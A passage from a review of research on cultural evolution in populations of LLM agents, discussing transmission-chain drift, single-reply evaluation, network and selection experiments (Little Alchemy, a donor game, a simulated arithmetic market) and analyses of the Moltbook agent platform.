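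Ghafouri and Ferrara also introduced a form of competition by putting four arguments about a policy into one text. Arguments that people find persuasive kept 25 per cent of their content, and weaker ones kept 14 per cent. The gap was small or absent when each argument was passed along the chain alone. But the direct test of whether competition harmed weak arguments more than strong ones was inconclusive (p = 0.13). The arguments were competing for space within a message, which is different from whole texts competing for readers.

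When models passed on emotional posts about a career change, anger, anxiety and joy remained the main emotion in about 90 per cent of chains or more, but disgust did so in only 4 per cent. Negative posts became more neutral, while positive ones hardly changed. This fits poorly with the preference for negative content in the 2023 ChatGPT experiments. The two studies measured different things under different instructions, but given their results, researchers have little reason to assume that every LLM shares the human negativity bias.

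In each of five surveys, about 200 people read either original texts or the versions from the end of the chain. Readers of the original news article answered 81 per cent of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for readers of the processed version. Almost nobody in the second group could give the number of new jobs or name the councillor who had voted against the project. Those details were probably missing from the processed text, so the lower score is weak evidence about the readers' memory.

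Survey respondents rated the processed texts about sweeteners more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, the rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. But the originals were deliberately one-sided, so any moderate rewrite might have scored higher. Agreement that a text about a controversial campus speaker presented both sides fairly, however, fell from 6.46 to 4.46 after processing. No group read a text after only one step, so the surveys can't separate the effect of a hundred retellings from that of the first.

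### How much a single reply reveals

Perez and colleagues conclude from the telephone game that existing methods of training and evaluation are "not suited to align the behavior of LLMs in multi-step settings". When they wrote, developers mostly fine-tuned models on ratings of single replies, and most benchmarks scored single replies too, although models were increasingly working on text from other models.

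Their main evidence is a comparison of the texts after the first step with those after each later step. For most combinations, the two distributions grew further apart, especially under the looser tasks. The statistical test treats the 100 texts in each distribution as independent, although they come from only 20 starting texts, so the exact p-values are not very reliable. Still, the trend recurs across models and properties, which supports the narrower claim that a model's first reply to a human-written text often does not show where a chain will end.

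To show why this matters, Perez and colleagues give an example from the Take inspiration task. Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine generations. A developer who tested only the first reply would have picked Mistral-7B and missed the later reversal. The example uses one of the 20 starting texts, with five runs per model. Across all the texts and tasks, the study found no reliable difference between the two models' toxicity attractors, with a credible interval for the difference of −0.0024 to 0.0056 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

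A better example, in the appendix, is a Mistral-7B chain under Continue in which a text about making Chinese chess more accessible went from 12 hashtags at step 13 to 283 at step 14. By step 45, little remained except hashtags and brief descriptions. A test of first replies would miss this kind of failure. Perez and colleagues filtered the hashtags out before their main analysis.

Even so, the failure at step 14 depended only on the instruction and the text from step 13, because the agents have no memory. A developer who gave Mistral-7B that text could have seen the problem in a single reply. Single-turn tests could therefore work for chains like these if they included text written by models as well as by people. Agents that remember earlier exchanges or pursue a goal together need longer tests, and some exist. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which describes static benchmarks as single-turn,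 tests models with games in which they exchange messages over several turns while a program checks their moves against formal rules.

The claim about training has less support. Perez and colleagues did not train any model on longer interactions, so they had nothing to compare single-turn training with. Toxicity, the property that developers most clearly train against, also had the best results in the chains, but the base models' results were similar, which suggests that fine-tuning is only part of the reason.

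Long chains that repeat one instruction can also miss how a text would change under a different one. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, 96 per cent of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious after 100 steps. When the model was then instructed to share the message with a human reader, the figure fell to 27 per cent in a single step.

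## Populations with networks and selection, and agents observed online

Later researchers have mostly cited *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* as an early example of its kind, and none of the studies described below reports using its software. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) summarize it more fully than most in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They write that the stories evolved in a punctuated way, as in humans, that denser networks led to more homogeneity, and that prompts and personalities affected the results. Their summary is accurate but sounds more certain than the original, in which Perez and colleagues called for more simulations before drawing conclusions about personalities.

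Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, groups the paper with studies of texts drifting towards attractors. Liu points out that none of these studies measures how well agents pass on knowledge of a task whose rules the researcher knows. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and compared a single agent, which played eight times and kept its whole history, with a chain of eight agents, which each played once and left the next player a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which after eight generations had learned about as much as the single agent after four games. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. When the writer of each note could consult the record of every earlier game, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest. The 2024 paper uses made-up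 stories, which have no correct version, so its design can show that texts changed but not whether the agents lost anything useful.

### Networks in a game with a score

The 2024 paper also could not show whether growing uniformity helped or harmed a group. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), including Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, chose a task in which diversity could matter. They had six GPT-3.5 agents play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. Fire and water, for example, make steam. The game has 720 items. Each agent started with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 attempts. Its prompt listed its neighbours' successful and unsuccessful combinations. In fully connected groups, all six agents were always neighbours. In groups with changing connections, agents worked in pairs and occasionally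 visited another pair for 50 steps.

Changing connections might help because some items need ingredients from separate lines of discovery. For example, a player needs scissors and a sheep to make wool. In a fully connected group, everyone may follow whichever line someone finds first, whereas separate pairs can explore both lines and combine the results when they meet.

The groups with changing connections discovered more items, but only after the researchers added a rule that copied each new item straight into the neighbours' inventories. Without this copying rule, the researchers saw no difference between the two kinds of group. The agents were slow to remake what their neighbours had made, and slowest in fully connected groups, perhaps because the prompts there were longer. The paper's abstract reports the advantage without mentioning the copying rule. Simple agents that combined items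 at random showed the same advantage, so it probably has more to do with the game and the copying rule than with language models.

A network matters only if agents use the information they receive through it. The 2024 simulations ensured that they did, because each agent's prompt contained little besides its neighbours' stories and an instruction to write something based on them.

Two years later, several of the same researchers questioned whether the network was the right thing to vary. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) point out that people share according to what others know and need, while a network sends information along its links regardless. They looked for better sharing rules in a version of the same game with ten agents and 150 steps, scored by the number of different items the group discovered. The main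 agents followed a simple model of human players rather than an LLM, and the model favours items that open up many further combinations. An LLM wrote candidate sharing rules as short computer programs, a simulation scored them, and the LLM used the results to write new ones.

The best rules from five such searches beat the best baseline by 33 per cent on average. Several shared only items that few agents owned. One reported failed combinations to agents who had both ingredients and might otherwise have wasted a turn trying them. The researchers also tried a ring and a caveman network, which are similar to two structures in the 2024 paper, but both performed much worse than the new rules.

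To find out why the rules worked, Colas and colleagues replayed the sharing schedules of the most successful rules, keeping who sent how many memories to whom and when, but picked the memories at random. The average score fell from 88 items to 67, about the same as for agents that shared nothing. The replayed games soon diverged from the originals, so the schedules no longer suited what the agents knew. The test shows that the schedules helped little without that match, but not how much the rules' success depended on choosing the right content rather than the right moment and recipient.

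The same rules gave agents run by Gemini 3.0 Flash an advantage of 16 per cent. The rules require a central program that can read every agent's inventory, and the researchers have not yet tested them on people. Perez, Oudeyer and Moulin-Frier co-wrote both this study and the 2024 paper, but this study builds on the Little Alchemy work and does not cite the 2024 paper.

### How much the neighbours explain

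The model may matter more than the network. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models argue about contested topics. They scored each post on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour) and tested which equations best predicted how the opinions changed. One of these, in simplified notation, is

zᵢ′ = u·mᵢ + v·sᵢ + w·b, with u + v + w = 1.

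Here zᵢ′ is agent i's next opinion, mᵢ a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' current opinions, sᵢ its starting opinion, and b the opinion the model leans towards on that topic. Including b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

The equation combines a network with an attractor. Suppose that starting opinions have no lasting effect (v = 0) and that all agents are equally influential. Averaging over the whole group then gives

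M′ = (1 − w)M + w·b = M + w(b − M),

where M is the group's average opinion. This is the earlier equation for story length, with b as the favoured value. With w = 0.2 and b = 0.5, a group that starts at −0.5 moves to −0.3 and then to −0.14, whoever is connected to whom. In this simple case, neighbours draw one another's opinions together, but only the model's leaning moves the average.

Agents with the same leaning would become more alike even if they never read one another's posts, and the same could be true of stories. The 2024 network study has no population in which each agent keeps retelling its own story, so nobody can say how much of the growing uniformity required contact between agents.

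### Agents that compete to survive

In all these populations, every agent stays to the end. In a 2024 study, Vallinder and Hughes instead removed the less successful agents. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give away resources and the recipient received twice the amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and six new agents replaced the rest, writing their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Over ten generations, average wealth, which measures cooperation in this game, rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even with Claude, it rose sharply in only three of the five runs. All three models are now old.

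Selection may not have caused the rise in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so generosity could have grown because the model tended to make strategies more generous when rewriting them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they didn't rule this out. They also suggest that Claude's agents were more generous from the start and that their strategies were better at punishing agents that gave little. Such punishment would help generous agents survive, though the effect looked weak. The Californian and Parisian schools disagree over questions like whether survival or rewriting contributed more to the rise.

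*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this problem. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged them one unit for each token, or short piece of text, they wrote.

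Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. For each replacement, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's system prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the market's rules, so they could not plan for survival.

The neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and two new ones took their place with prompts rewritten from those of randomly chosen members of the population. Prompts still varied and passed from one agent to another, but success had no effect on which prompts spread. Any consistent trend would therefore come from how Claude rewrites prompts. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

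| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The payment rules explain much of this. Under fines, an agent that answers correctly with probability a earns on average

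100 − 500(1 − a) = 500a − 400

per round, so it needs to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37 per cent, it loses 215 units per round and will usually be bankrupt after a few rounds. Under token charges, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average agent still used 160 in the last round and was therefore still losing money, which helps to explain why bankruptcies were more than twice as common in that market.

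Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nothing penalised correct answers, because an agent needs tokens to work through a long multiplication. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy were strongly correlated (r = 0.82). By the end, surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Under fines, the prompts instead told agents to work step by step and check their calculations.

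Accuracy rose to 94 per cent in the market with fines, but it also rose without selection, from 38 to 67 per cent in the neutral condition. The neutral rise was not statistically significant with ten runs (p = 0.117), but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Selection may therefore not explain the whole gain of 57 percentage points in the market with fines, which finished 27 points above the neutral condition. This gap may understate the effect of selection, because neutral prompts were rewritten more often. The neutral populations replaced two agents per round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. In the token market, selection reversed any tendency towards elaboration that came from rewriting.

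Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The experiment shows convincingly that selection can change a population of LLM agents without any of them aiming for the result. However, the researchers tested only one model, and because the agents never communicate, the experiment doesn't show how selection would interact with the exchange of stories or opinions.

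### Whether the 2024 populations undergo selection

Pilgrim and colleagues describe the 2024 study as "without selection" and similar to their neutral condition. This is true of its agents, since all ten keep their places in the network whatever they write, and the simulation never rewards any of them.

Stories can still compete, because the default prompt in the 2024 paper asks each agent to pick the two stories it prefers and combine them. The more agents pick a story, the more descendants it has in the next generation. In the neutral condition of the market experiment, by contrast, which prompts have descendants depends only on chance.

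How much selection took place depends on whether the agents had similar preferences. In a fully connected population of ten, each agent picks two of the nine stories it receives. If they all choose at random, the probability that nobody picks a given story is (7/9)⁹, or about 0.10, so on average about one story in ten leaves no descendants. If they all rank the stories the same way, seven of the ten leave no descendants. Every agent picks the top two, except that the two agents that wrote those stories don't receive their own and pick the third instead.

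The paper does not report which of these cases was closer to the truth. The prompt limits agents' output to the finished story, so it doesn't show which stories they picked. A researcher could ask each agent to name its two stories, and shuffle the list to check that the agent wasn't just favouring the first ones. It would also be easy to add a neutral control, in which the software picks two stories at random for each agent to combine.

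The experiments also differed in how much opportunity they gave agents to select stories. Agents in the chain of fifty and in the circle had no choice of stories, so the network comparison was between a structure with no selection and a fully connected one with plenty of room for it. The Repeat and MinorChanges prompts also let agents choose one story from nine, while the MaximizeDifference prompt does not tell them to choose.

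### Agents observed on Moltbook

Researchers can also study agents outside experiments. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) analysed about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from its first twelve days, up to 8 February.

They found little convergence. The average content of a day's posts soon became almost constant, but individual posts stayed very different from one another. Posts did not form tighter clusters after the first three days, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. Individual agents were as likely to move away from the average as towards it.

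The constant average is weak evidence of a shared culture, because a large group of agents that ignored one another would also have a stable average. If each agent kept to its own mix of topics, random variation in the daily average would shrink with the square root of the number of posts. With 10,000 posts a day, it would be a hundredth of the variation between individual posts.

Li and colleagues tested for mutual influence more directly. They checked whether an agent's next posts moved towards its own most popular recent posts and away from its least popular ones, and compared the result with the same calculation using shuffled votes. They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, to see whether they became more like that post, using a random post from the same day as the baseline. Neither votes nor commenting had a measurable effect. No agents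 stayed influential for long, and when the researchers published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential users or notable posts, only one received valid replies.

These baselines make the study more informative than a simple description of the network, but twelve days is a short time for a culture to form. The comment test requires agents that post often before and after a comment, and the content of the most active agents changed least. The measures track topics and wording, so they could miss the spread of a skill or a rule of behaviour.

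In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) review a Moltbook archive covering several months and reach a different conclusion. They write that agents form communities, reinforce local norms and influence one another, and that some correct others' behaviour. Influence may have grown over the longer period. But they describe no comparison with shuffled or random data, and agents built on similar models might enforce the same norm because of their training rather than by learning it from one another.

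Researchers cannot use Moltbook to test the network effect from the 2024 simulations unless they control who reads what. Agents there choose which posts to comment on, so connected agents could resemble one another because they influence each other or because they prefer similar agents. The agents also differ in their models, instructions and memories. Li and colleagues describe the platform as free of human users, while Najarro and colleagues write that its agents interact with people too. An operator could test the effect properly by randomly varying which posts each agent sees.

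Agents on Moltbook can ignore what they read, so their lack of convergence does not contradict the simulations either. It does cast doubt on how well the simulations represent such a platform. Agents in the 2024 simulations had to write their stories from their neighbours' stories, but in Moltbook's first twelve days there was little sign that agents built on one another's posts unless someone instructed them to.
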